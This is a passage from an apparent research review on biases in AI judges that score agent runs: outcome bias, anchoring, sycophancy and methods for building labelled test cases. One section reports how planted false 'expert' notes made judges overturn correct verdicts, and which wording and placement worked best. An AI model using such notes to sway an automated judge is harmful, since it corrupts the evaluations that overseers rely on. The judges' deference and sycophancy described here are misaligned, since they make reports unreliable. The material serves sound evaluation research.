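In the main experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries, so one label was false even in the Truth condition. The summaries were also very similar in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 comparisons in which each judge chose summary 1 when asked for a direct verdict.

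| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Most of the shift in the judges' choices seems to come from the presence of labels rather than from their content. Compared with Blind, Truth moved choices towards summary 1, which had the language-model label. Swapping the labels also moved choices towards summary 1, although the language-model label was then on summary 2, and the meaningless badges did the same for four of the five judges. Comparing only Blind with Truth would miss this and suggest that the judges favour whatever has the language-model label. The details are uncertain because the paper's text and table captions are inconsistent about which summary the swapped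 labels favoured, and the paper reports no confidence intervals.

Mistral-7B chose summary 1 every time in both Truth and Flip, so swapping the labels made no difference when it received only one set. But in Reveal-After, when it received the swapped labels first and then the original ones, it changed its verdict in 76% of cases. Much of that change must come from the correction itself or from being asked again. A tester who shows a judge one outcome and then replaces it with the other could run into the same effect.

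Tapwal and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the judge write notes with supporting quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone. This nearly eliminated the effect of the labels. But the judges called 82–94% of the pairs ties even without labels. That was reasonable for pairs this similar but, as with the judge that gives every step 7 out of 10, it doesn't show whether they would still have recognised a clearly better summary.

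When the two summaries were identical, the judges called a tie in at least 97.6% of comparisons despite the different labels. This could mean that a label affects the verdict only when the texts differ at least slightly. But the paper does not specify which prompt produced these ties, and the direct prompt produced none in the other conditions.

Scores from an earlier review can also shift a judge's scores. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below 4. Every model's average score fell, with the largest drop (0.706) for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, although one model's drop of 0.009 was indistinguishable from zero. The average drop was 0.047 for code reviews and 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of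 text.

Kapetanovic and colleagues included something close to a control edit, a prompt that described the text as a revision but gave no earlier score. It usually had a smaller effect than the prompt that gave a score, but that prompt also added an attempt number, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score. Every planted score was low, so the experiment did not test whether a high one would have raised the ratings.

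### False verdicts and judges that can check

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges resist a false verdict when they can investigate for themselves. The judges could read an agent's full trajectory and then check its work with tools such as database queries or web searches. The runs came from five sets of tasks, which covered databases, file systems, web research, terminal commands and software repair. Each set had its own automatic check of whether the agent had succeeded.

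Each judge first decided three times whether the agent had completed the task, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then decided three more times with a note in its instructions claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The table covers the runs that a judge had originally got right, so the note was false for all of them. The percentages are based on the combined counts from the five sets.

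| Judge | Originally correct verdicts | Overturned by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) |

The rates for individual sets range from 3%, for Sonnet 4.6 on software repair, to 77%, for Qwen3-235B on database tasks. The 77% is based on only 47 runs. In the software repair set, Sonnet was judging runs by the same model, which might have made it less likely to change its judgment.

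Some verdicts would have changed by chance, even without a note. Taking the majority of three readings reduces this noise but does not remove it, and a second set of three readings without a note would have measured it. When the note was a casual remark by someone who had "only skimmed" the run, 8% of correct verdicts changed, compared with 26% for the expert's note in a matched comparison. Chance therefore explains at most about 8 of the 26 percentage points, unless the casual remark made the judges more stable.

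In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run when it saw no note. When the note was included, the judge again found all 200 and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the run in deference to the expert. In another run, the judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then guessed that the official check looked in a different folder. If only the result line in the shop's log changed, a judge could similarly invent a hidden fault in the agent's code to reconcile "failure" with 40 passing tests.

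The note's effect also depended on whether it reported failure or success. On database tasks, false reports of failure overturned 61% of correct verdicts, while false reports of success overturned 34%. Reports of failure also overturned a larger share on file, web research and terminal tasks. On software repair, however, reports of success overturned 36% and reports of failure only 21%, so a test that planted only reports of failure would have understated the effect on those tasks.

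Brown and colleagues varied the note's wording and position in a separate experiment. Sonnet 4.6 read failed runs and marked which errors from a list they contained. The researchers then added a note claiming that the listed errors were present, and measured what share of the previously unmarked errors Sonnet now marked.

| Change to the note | Share of remaining errors marked |
|---|---|
| From a domain expert | 80% |
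| From no named source | 62% |
| From an automated checker | 54% |
| From an earlier AI judge | 38% |
| Automated checker, "definitely" | 62% |
| Automated checker, "possibly" | 22% |
| Strongest note, in the judge's instructions | 77% |
| Strongest note, as a message after the trajectory | 66% |
| Strongest note, as an extra agent message at the end | 43% |

A result line in a log looks more like an automated checker's claim than an expert's opinion, and it appears in the trajectory rather than in the judge's instructions. The main experiment put a confident expert's opinion in the instructions, so it may overstate how much a reversed result line would influence the same judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length, so here, unlike in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, the content of the claim mattered a great deal.

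### Why an opinion is not an outcome

A planted opinion may deserve some weight even when it is wrong. Suppose a judge's own checks make it 95% sure that the agent succeeded, and an expert whose verdicts are right 95% of the time reports a failure. If their errors are independent, the odds of success become

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 1

so the judge should now think that success and failure are equally likely. It has no way of knowing that the expert is fictional. In the database example, counting the 200 records should have left the judge much more than 95% sure, so deferring was still a mistake. But not every overturned verdict in the experiment was necessarily irrational.

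The notes always opposed the judge's first verdict, so they supported the correct answer whenever that verdict was wrong. Adding one line telling Sonnet not to defer to earlier verdicts prevented over two-thirds of the harmful changes, but also more than half of the helpful ones.

The main experiment also differed from a test of outcome bias because the judge had to decide whether the agent had completed the task, so the correct response to a false note was to disbelieve it. In a test of outcome bias, the ending is a real part of the record, and the judge should believe it without letting it change the step score. A judge might therefore do well on either test and badly on the other. For example, it might detect every false note but still mark down good steps after real failures.

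Changing the environment could turn the database run into a test of outcome bias. In both versions, the agent copies the 200 records correctly and counts them before it stops. In the second version, a random disk fault then empties the table. A judge that inspects the two databases will correctly find 200 records in the first and none in the second. It should report that the customer's data is missing after the fault, but give the copying step the same score in both versions.

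## What changes when the outcome is hidden from the judge?

A developer with thousands of old logs may not have time to build a second ending for each one. It is much easier to have the judge score every run twice, once with its real ending and once without. The comparison also helps developers decide whether to show the judge the outcome, a choice they have to make anyway. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* that showing the judge the final verdict is a default in deployed evaluation systems. Scoring each run both ways measures how that default changes the scores.

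### What two scores of one run can identify

Let *J*(*h*, *a*, hidden) be the judge's score for a step when the record does not reveal the outcome. The effect of access to the outcome is

*J*(*h*, *a*, good) − *J*(*h*, *a*, hidden) for a successful run, and

*J*(*h*, *a*, bad) − *J*(*h*, *a*, hidden) for a failed run.

Subtracting the failure effect from the success effect cancels the hidden-outcome score and leaves the outcome sensitivity *S*. But a real run ended only one way, so the shown-or-hidden design gives only one of the two effects for each step. It measures how seeing the actual outcome changes the judge's score, not how much higher the judge scores the same step when shown a success rather than a failure.

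These invented scores for the refund step show how far apart the two quantities can be.

| Judge | Hidden | After success | After failure | Success effect | Failure effect | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to both endings | 7 | 9 | 6 | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| Assumes success unless told otherwise | 8.7 | 9 | 6 | +0.3 | −2.7 | 3 |
| Prefers complete records | 7 | 8 | 8 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The judge that prefers complete records has no outcome bias, but its score still changes when the ending appears. The judge that assumes success has a sensitivity of three points, and a tester who used only successful runs would hardly notice. Suppose a judge fills in a missing ending by averaging over the endings it expects, with probability *p* of success:

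*J*(*h*, *a*, hidden) = *p* × *J*(*h*, *a*, good) + (1 − *p*) × *J*(*h*, *a*, bad)

The success effect is then (1 − *p*)*S* and the failure effect is −*pS*. With *p* = 0.9, the size of the effect is a tenth of the sensitivity for successful runs and nine tenths for failed runs.

Pooling successes and failures can also make opposite effects cancel out. If a log contains two failures for every success, the effects for the judge in the top row, +2 on successes and −1 on failures, average to zero. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this, but the difference between their averages is still not *S*, because the groups contain different steps.

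### Hiding more than the verdict

Deleting the line that states a run's result rarely hides the result from the judge. For example, if the bank rejects a transfer while the agent is still working, the rest of the log contains an apology and an offer of store credit. The length of a run can also be a clue, since an agent that used every action it was allowed probably did not finish. A judge that infers the result from such clues will give similar scores with and without the deleted line, and the tester may mistake this for resistance to outcome bias.

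The safest record to give the judge ends with the action, before the tool's response. *Counsel* comes close to this, and its judge reads each step separately, without seeing its own comments on earlier steps. A judge that reads the whole log and then scores every step in one reply has already read the outcome of each step, except perhaps the last.

A tester who wants to keep the later steps can check how much they reveal by asking a fresh session of the judge to guess the outcome. The judge guesses first from the prefix and the action, then from the complete log without its verdict line. The first guesses may beat chance, because good steps lead to success more often. But if the judge is right 65% of the time from the prefix and 95% from the complete log, removing the verdict line has hidden very little.

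### A verdict added to 1,255 runs

Yan and colleagues studied coding agents that write regression tests. A regression test is a short program that should fail while a bug is present and pass once someone fixes it. Each agent received a real software project with an unfixed bug, a description of the bug, and tools for reading files and running tests. Agents built on three Qwen3 models produced 1,255 trajectories on 158 tasks.

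An evaluator ran each submitted test once on the buggy code. A good test fails at this point because the bug is still there. Of the 1,255 runs, 722 ended with a test that failed, 186 with one that passed, 232 with one that could not run and 115 with no test. Each run's outcome is its *terminal verdict*, which a developer would normally see.

A test can fail for the wrong reason, so the researchers added a stricter check, the *sealed endpoint*, which used material the agents never saw. The test had to pass after the real fix was applied, pass again when rerun, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 tests met this standard, all of them among the 722.

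The main judge, Qwen3-32B, rated each run from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The prompt asked about the quality of the work and did not ask for a prediction. The average is a score for the whole run, so it is similar to a step score but not the same.

The judge scored the same runs under four conditions, which the table compares by AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run that met the sealed endpoint scored higher than a randomly chosen run that did not, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

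| What the judge read | AUC | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The trajectory alone | 0.728 | |
| The trajectory and the terminal verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (0.061 to 0.149) |
| The trajectory and the real fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to 0.043) |
| The trajectory without tool outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to 0.050) |

Only the verdict had a clear effect. It also raised the AUC of a smaller judge that reasons before scoring, by 0.071. Yan and colleagues had expected the real fix to matter more, since a judge could check the agent's test against it. The result for tool outputs is less certain because the interval is wide, and another judge, Qwen3-14B, lost 0.047 without them. The larger judge may have relied on the agent's own account of its work, which stayed in the record.

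The trajectory alone also revealed part of the outcome. The agents could try their tests on the buggy code before submitting them, so a judge could often guess the terminal verdict from the log. The gain of 0.103 therefore comes from stating a result that was already partly visible, and it might have been larger if the comparison had used a record that hid the outcome completely.

### Better reading, or the verdict repeated?

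The higher AUC does not show that the judge read the runs any better, because no test could meet the sealed endpoint without also getting the favourable verdict. Imagine a judge that ignores the trajectory, gives 1 to every run whose test failed on the buggy code, and gives 0 to all the others. All 208 runs that met the endpoint receive a 1. Of the other 1,047 runs, 514 receive a 1 and 533 receive a 0, so the AUC is

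(533 + ½ × 514) / 1,047 ≈ 0.75

This judge has a higher AUC than the judge that read every run without the verdict, which scored 0.728. (Yan and colleagues report 0.668 for the verdict alone, but that figure comes from a statistical model that had to predict each software project using data from the others.) A judge could therefore improve its AUC by adding a bonus to its blind score whenever the verdict is favourable, which is also how an outcome-biased judge would behave.

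The researchers then measured how much each score would improve the predictions of a developer who already knew the verdict and the cost of the run. The blind score raised the AUC of those predictions by 0.050, and the score from the judge that had seen the verdict raised it by 0.056. That judge's large advantage had nearly disappeared, as one would expect if most of it came from the verdict.

Knowing the verdict may still have helped the judge notice something in the run. An appendix tests this with a prediction model that already includes the verdict, the cost and the blind score, and lets the weight of the blind score depend on the verdict. Adding the score from the judge that had seen the verdict changed the AUC by between −0.005 and +0.027 (95% interval). This is no clear evidence that the judge read the run better, although the upper end is about half of what the blind score itself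 contributed. A simpler check would compare the two scores within the 722 runs that shared a verdict, where repeating the verdict cannot help.

None of these figures can be converted into points of outcome sensitivity. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that gave every run two extra points would have the same AUC. The judge also read only true verdicts, so the study measures the effect of access to the outcome and cannot compare favorable and unfavorable verdicts on the same run.

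Hiding the verdict helps only if the judge can find something useful without it. Four smaller judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, added no clear information beyond the verdict and the cost. Qwen3-32B did, but accounting for eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read, reduced its contribution from 0.050 to 0.020. The cleanest evidence that it recognised good work comes from 46 pairs of runs by the same agent on the same task, with the same verdict but opposite results at the sealed endpoint. The blind score favoured the better run in 26 pairs and the worse run in 9, and tied in 11. The sample is small, and 91% of all runs that met the endpoint came from two software projects.

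### Revealing the run a little at a time

Liu and colleagues varied how much of a run the judge could read in the household simulation ALFWorld. Three of their six judges were general language models. The other three were *decision models* such as JEV, which return a choice or a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. The rise in JEV's average score described earlier came from successful runs, so it shows only the effect of success, and there is no failure effect to compare it with.

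The researchers removed the success labels but kept ALFWorld's last observation, so a judge can still tell that the task is complete when it reads, for example, that the agent has put a heated mug in the cabinet. In WebShop, a shopping simulation, they replaced the final page with "Shopping process has ended", which hides more of the outcome.

To see what the additional text changed, the researchers ranked the actions within each of 167 runs by score, then revealed more of the run in stages. Runs had about 17 actions each. When JEV saw only the environment's response to an action, the action's rank moved an average of 1.95 places from its rank without the response. With the whole run visible, the average shift was 3.30 places. An equal bonus for every action in a successful run would leave the order unchanged, so the judge must have been reacting to something more specific. The shifts do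 not show that the new order was more accurate, and actions with nearly equal scores can swap places for trivial reasons.

One run may show what happened. The agent was supposed to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but it put the mug away cold before correcting itself.

| Action | JEV's score from the prefix | With the environment's response | With the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look around again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
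| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Here, including the later events made JEV's scores better measures of soundness. The task required a heated mug from the start, so a careful reader of the prefix could have seen that opening the microwave was sensible and that storing a cold mug was not. JEV's scores reflected this only when its input showed the agent using the microwave. Hiding the rest of the run would have prevented outcome bias, but it would also have removed the information that corrected JEV's mistake.

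The scores from whole runs were also better for training, as long as the judge answered a suitable question. The table shows how often a small model completed its tasks after training with different scores from JEV.

| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| "Did this action help?", prefix | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| "Did this action help?", whole run | 82.9% | 71.4% |
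| "Will the task succeed?", prefix | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| "Will the task succeed?", whole run | 69.3% | 68.3% |

When the judge had to predict success, showing it the whole run eliminated the benefit on ALFWorld, and the model did worse than with the final reward alone. The prompt that asked whether an action helped also included a warning that later failure does not erase earlier progress and that later success does not justify a detour. That warning may have limited any outcome bias, but the study did not test the prompt without it.

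These results come from simulations where luck matters little. In ALFWorld, a microwave heats the mug if the agent uses it correctly, so a later event is usually good evidence about an earlier action. At a refund desk where banks sometimes reject valid transfers, showing the judge the whole run could have a much worse effect on its scores.

### The case for showing the judge the ending

Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, would deliberately give the judge the outcome. They argue that a judge without it cannot tell which flaws mattered, so it has to criticise everything that could be better, including matters of taste, and that a judge given the outcome can work backwards to the cause.

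Their system shows why this is attractive. One agent prepares the data, the next trains a model, and the last, an analyst, uses the model to make predictions. If the analyst's program crashes because a file is missing, the judge should blame the agent that failed to save it. The crash helps the judge notice this omission, which is easy to overlook in a long log.

For future work, Li and colleagues propose a method they call *reward backpropagation*. A judge first gives each step *t* a process score *p*ₜ without knowing the outcome. It then starts from the outcome and moves backwards through the run, assigning each step a contribution Δₜ and passing on whatever it has not yet explained. The final score is

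*f*ₜ = *αp*ₜ + *β*Δₜ

where *α* and *β* set the weights. Good actions in failed runs receive a negative Δₜ, which Li and colleagues count as an advantage.

The difficulty is that the contributions should also add up, approximately, to the value of the outcome:

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T ≈ value of the outcome

where *T* is the number of steps. This leaves no room for luck. If five sound steps lead to a refund that fails because of a closed card, and the failure is worth −10, the five steps have to share −10 between them. Adding a separate term for events outside the agent's control would solve the problem, but only if the judge recognised bad luck when it saw it.

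Li and colleagues have not tested this method. The system they did test raised the success rate on data problems from 50.0% to 66.7% on six held-out tasks, at the best point of a single training run. Its judge saw the tool output that followed each action, but received the correct answers only when scoring the last agent's final action. The improvement is therefore some evidence for scoring individual actions, but very little evidence about the effect of showing the judge how the run ended.

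The prompt for that system also makes the process score depend partly on the outcome. It tells the judge to blame the agent responsible for a missing file, but its scoring guide assigns only 2 or 3 points out of 10 when code "crashed due to upstream failures". It also caps the analyst's score at 3 if the final predictions have an AUC below 0.55. An analyst that did everything correctly with a poor model from the previous agent would still score badly.

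*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has a more mathematical reason for revealing the outcome. It builds on a method that compares how likely an action was once the outcome *o* is known with how likely it was beforehand. By Bayes' rule,

P(*a* | *h*, *o*) / P(*a* | *h*) = P(*o* | *h*, *a*) / P(*o* | *h*)

so the ratio is above 1 when the action made the outcome more likely. In the earlier example with a 90% tool and a 60% tool, each chosen half the time, the ratio for the better tool is 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2 for success and 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4 for failure. Choosing the better tool makes failure less likely, and the ratio reflects this even in a run where the tool happened to fail. Calculated correctly, this kind of hindsight doesn't punish bad luck.

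But the method puts the outcome in a language model's prompt and relies on the model to estimate P(*a* | *h*, *o*), rather than counting outcomes over many runs. A model with hindsight bias may get this estimate wrong, and the mathematics does not correct the error. Zhang has a similar concern about C3, a method where a model imagines how a run would have gone without a particular turn. The result depends on that model, unless someone checks the score against real reruns.

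All of these methods try to measure a step's contribution rather than its soundness. A step is sound if it can be expected to contribute. Suppose a completed refund contributes 10 points, a rejected one contributes nothing, and banks reject 2% of transfers. A sound refund then contributes 9.8 points on average, but it contributes nothing in a run where the bank rejects it because the card is closed.

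Training on thousands of runs can average out this kind of luck, but a developer investigating one failed run can't do that, so it makes sense to score soundness first, without showing the judge the ending, and to keep that score separate from any later estimate of contribution. Li and colleagues' *p*ₜ would work as the soundness score as long as it wasn't combined with Δₜ. If both weights are 1, a sound refund with *p*ₜ = 9 and Δₜ = −4 gets a combined score of 5, and a mediocre refund could get the same score in a run where nothing went wrong.

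### Can the judge just ignore the ending?

It would be convenient to show the judge the whole run and tell it to ignore the outcome. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests whether telling a model to ignore information works as well as withholding it. The paper covers race and gender bias and *sycophancy*, the tendency to side with the user, but not outcome bias.

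For race and gender, the researchers used 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each had eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, and one that mentioned neither. They measured, in log-odds, how strongly a model favoured "yes" over "no". A shift of 1.34 would turn an even chance into 79%. The table shows how far, on average, the answers were from the same model's answers when it really did not know the person's race or gender.

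| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. But the average differences between racial and gender groups mostly shrank, so a tester who looked only at those averages would have thought the instructions helped. Some of the extra distance may come from the added wording, which can make a model more likely to answer "yes" whoever the person is, but that is still a problem for anyone who wants the score a blind judge would have given.

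Instructions can also overcorrect. In 60 disputes between two people, both models favoured whichever side the user claimed as their own. Instructing GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side by 5.94 log-odds. Similarly, a step judge told not to let outcomes sway it might give sound steps extra credit after failures.

Actually withholding the information worked better. Christian and Mazor gave each model the answer of a fresh copy of itself that had read only the redacted case. On the race and gender decisions, the models mostly adopted this blind answer. Their responses were closer to it than they had been with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 followed its blind copy in 79% of cases, but more often when the copy sided with the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). The bias became much smaller but did not disappear. If a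 developer can get a blind score, using it directly is simpler than letting a judge that knows the outcome revise it.

Knowing how events turned out may be just as hard to set aside. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) had nine models forecast 470 questions whose answers were already known, using only what people knew before an earlier date. It compared events from before each model's training data ended with later ones, which the model could not have learned about. Telling a model to ignore what it knew about an outcome was a poor substitute for the model not knowing it.

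Newer models may do better. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), models played characters who could not hear or understand part of a conversation. Most of the 11 open-weight models could identify what their character had perceived, but in most replies they used information the character did not have. Most of the six proprietary models kept to what the character knew. A judge could likewise recognise that the agent could not have known about the closed card and still mark down the refund, so asking the judge what the agent knew is not enough to test the judge.

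A direct test for outcomes would have the judge score the refund step three times: from the prefix and the action alone, from the whole run, and from the whole run with an instruction to ignore the ending. If a random bank fault caused the failure and the scores were 9, 6 and 7.5, the instruction would have removed half of the outcome's effect. If the third score were 10, the instruction would have overcorrected. The first score, which is blind to the outcome, is a good standard here because a random fault gives no evidence about whether the refund step was sound. When the ending does give such evidence, as with the reversal of the $80 refund, the blind score might be wrong.

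## How is the true quality of a step established?

A matched pair can show that a judge's score depends on the outcome even if nobody knows how good the step was. Let *q* be the step's true quality on the judge's scale. The judge's errors after the two endings are

*J*(*h*, *a*, good) − *q* and *J*(*h*, *a*, bad) − *q*

and *q* disappears when the tester subtracts the second from the first, which leaves the outcome sensitivity *S*. A judge that gives the refund step 9 after a success and 6 after a failure has a sensitivity of three points, whatever the step deserves.

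Subtracting one score from the other does not show which is wrong. The judge is punishing bad luck if the step deserves a 9 and rewarding good luck if it deserves a 6, and a developer has to know which to correct the scores. The two-by-two design also needs steps known to be good or bad, because otherwise a judge that gives every step a 7 would pass.

*Lessons from Luck* could identify the better decision from logs of how often each tool had succeeded, but few steps come with such a log. Testers usually have to build a known fault into a run, calculate what an action was worth, rerun the agent from the same point, or ask experts.

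### Building a fault into a correct run

Mohammadi gets exact labels by starting from runs with no mistakes. A script works through the support desk's procedure in six steps, from verifying the customer to sending the reply, and an automatic test confirms that the script breaks no rule and reaches the right result in every case. A second program then changes the script's list of tool calls at one step, for example by deleting the eligibility check, and runs the edited list in a fresh copy of the desk. The desk produces all the tool responses, so a request for an invented product returns a real lookup error.

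This gave Mohammadi 400 trajectories, 100 without a fault and 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Every faulty run has a *clean parent*, the correct run it came from. The program that makes the change also records where it is, so nobody has to read a run to label it. The labels also cover faults that an automatic checker would miss. A checker with eight rules caught every fault of four kinds and none of the other two kinds.

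For this to work, the desk must let the agent make mistakes. Its refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, as Mohammadi expects a real payment system would. A fault is *silent* if the case still ends with the right refund or handover, and *loud* if it does not. For example, an agent that skips the eligibility check refunds the full price. This fault is silent when the customer is due a full refund, but loud when the policy deducts a restocking fee.

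Two judges built on the same 14-billion-parameter model read these runs. One saw only the customer's request and the final reply, while the other saw every step and had to check each in turn. Mohammadi compares them by *paired discrimination*:

paired discrimination = share of faults flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

This is the quality difference from the two-by-two design, adapted to a judge that answers only "faulty" or "not faulty".

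| Fault | Right result anyway? | Flagged by reply-only judge | Paired discrimination, reply-only judge | Paired discrimination, step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Always | 34% | 0 | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Always | 34% | 0 | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | At full price | 74% | 0 | +1.00 |
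| Refunds an unauthorised amount | Never | 76% | 0 | +1.00 |
| Stops before resolving the case | Never | 100% | +0.66 | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Always | 50% | +0.16 | +0.18 |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge could not detect them, yet it flagged 34% to 76% of them. An agent can skip the check or refund the wrong amount only when a refund is due. This judge flagged many replies that announced a refund, so it flagged those two faults most often. The other two faults can occur in any type of case, including the many handovers that this judge never flagged.

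These percentages were also unstable. When Mohammadi reran the judge with identical input on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the range fell to between 20% and 26%, while paired discrimination remained zero.

Pairing matters particularly for a tester who wants to compare good and bad endings. Raw flag rates can overstate how well a judge detects faults. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones, but these rates were only 39 and 5 percentage points higher than the rates for their clean parents. All of that difference came from the two kinds of fault that change the reply. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of all faults but also every clean run, so its paired discrimination was about zero.

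### Bad steps with good endings

The two-by-two design needs steps that are bad by a known standard in runs that end well, and silent faults provide them. Mohammadi's collection has 175. Its 125 loud faults are less useful for testing outcome bias because the fault itself causes the bad result, so the outcome is evidence about the step's quality. The collection has no sound steps in runs that end badly, because nothing at this desk goes wrong by chance.

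Adding the bank from the refund example would complete the design. The collection has 25 full-price cases in which the agent skipped the eligibility check. A tester could take these and their clean parents and make two versions of each run, one ending with an overnight transfer that completes and the other with a transfer that fails because of a random fault. This would produce 100 records with exact labels, in which the ending does not depend on whether the agent made the check.

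These labels are binary, however. Looking up an order twice wastes a call, while refunding without a check risks the shop's money, but each counts as one fault. The labels can show that a judge should score the clean step higher, but not by how much. They also measure quality against a written procedure, so a flawed procedure can produce wrong labels.

Built-in faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so a judge that identifies them perfectly could do much worse on an agent's own mistakes. Mohammadi let a real model run the desk for 60 cases, and automatic checks flagged 13 of them, all because the agent had stopped too early. A step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had built in. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution. The program that inserts faults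 never produces this pattern. The sample is small, and the same model was both agent and judge.

### Calculating what an action was worth

A procedure does not cover every choice. Where several actions are permissible, a tester can compare their expected results. The *value* of an action is

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[result | *h*, *a*, later policy]

where the *later policy* is the rule that chooses every action after this one (it has nothing to do with the shop's refund policy).

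Suppose the bank now answers at once, and 10% of customers have closed the card on file. The agent can send the money immediately or first ask the customer to confirm the card. A refund is worth 10 points if it arrives immediately, 9.5 if the agent asked first, 8 if the bank rejected one transfer before a second went through, and 0 if it never arrives. After a rejection, a careful later policy asks for another card, while a careless one closes the case.

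| First action | Card open (90%) | Card closed (10%) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send now, careful later policy | 10 | 8 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8 |
| Send now, careless later policy | 10 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0 |
| Ask first, either later policy | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Sending the money now is better by 0.3 points if the agent will handle a rejection well, but asking first is better by 0.5 if it will not. A step's value is therefore incomplete unless the tester states the agent's later policy. The tester also has to state the points assigned to each outcome, because asking first would be better in both cases if the shop cared less about speed and valued a refund after a question at 9.9.

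None of these values depends on whether a particular customer's card was closed. Suppose instead that the tester takes the labels from an oracle, a reference that works out the best action using the status of every card. When the card is closed, sending is worth 8 and asking is worth 9.5, so the oracle labels sending a mistake. When the card is open, sending is worth 10 and asking is still worth 9.5, so the oracle labels sending correct, even though the agent could not tell the two customers apart.

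Labels from an all-knowing oracle would invalidate a test of outcome bias because they depend on the same fact that decides the outcome. A judge that marked the agent down after every rejection would agree with these labels, so the tester would count its bias as accuracy. A fair judge would appear to make errors whenever the card was closed.

### An oracle with only the agent's information

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, built a simulation in which a fairer oracle is possible. An agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, including port congestion and the health of a supplier, affect the costs, but the agent sees only indirect signs of them, such as how long ships wait for a berth. The oracle receives the same weekly report as the agent. Each week it does the following:

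1. It updates the probability of each hidden condition from the latest signs, using Bayes' rule.
2. It samples about 200 possible futures from those probabilities.
3. It estimates what each action on a short list would cost in every one of those futures, assuming that a simple reordering rule takes over in later weeks.
4. It carries out the cheapest action.

Every action faces the same sampled futures, which makes the comparison less noisy. The reordering rule is the later policy in the definition above.

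Deb and Krishnan contrast this with earlier benchmarks. The reference policy in one retail simulation reads hidden data from the simulator, and another benchmark calculates the best orders after demand is known. An agent could do worse than these references because it lacked information or because it used its information badly, and the comparison can't distinguish the two. The *STOCKTAKE* oracle still has one advantage over the agent. It has the exact probabilities with which conditions change, while the agent gets only a description in words, which somewhat disadvantages the agent in the comparison.

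The oracle sometimes does worse than a lucky choice, as a fair oracle should. In 33 of 196 runs, the agent's costs were below the oracle's average for the same sequence of events. In one of the 50 sequences, even a reordering rule that ignored every warning sign cost less than the oracle. This could not happen with an all-knowing oracle that always chose the best orders.

*STOCKTAKE* scores whole runs rather than steps, but the oracle's calculation contains what a step label needs:

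loss from a step = expected cost of the agent's action − expected cost of the cheapest action

A tester would have to add the agent's order to the short list and start from the agent's stock. The calculation should also include any reports the agent had bought, because the agent can buy them on the canal and on one supplier, and the oracle never does. Since the agent's orders don't affect the hidden conditions, the tester could then draw new events for the weeks after the order and get matched endings with a calculated label. Deb and Krishnan have not tried this.

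An exact calculation is not necessarily a fair one. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, calculated the value of every action by agents repairing a small simulated computer network. They tracked the state of each part of the network and counted how many were broken, which is also the minimum number of repairs still needed. Each action then receives

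score = broken parts before − broken parts after − 1

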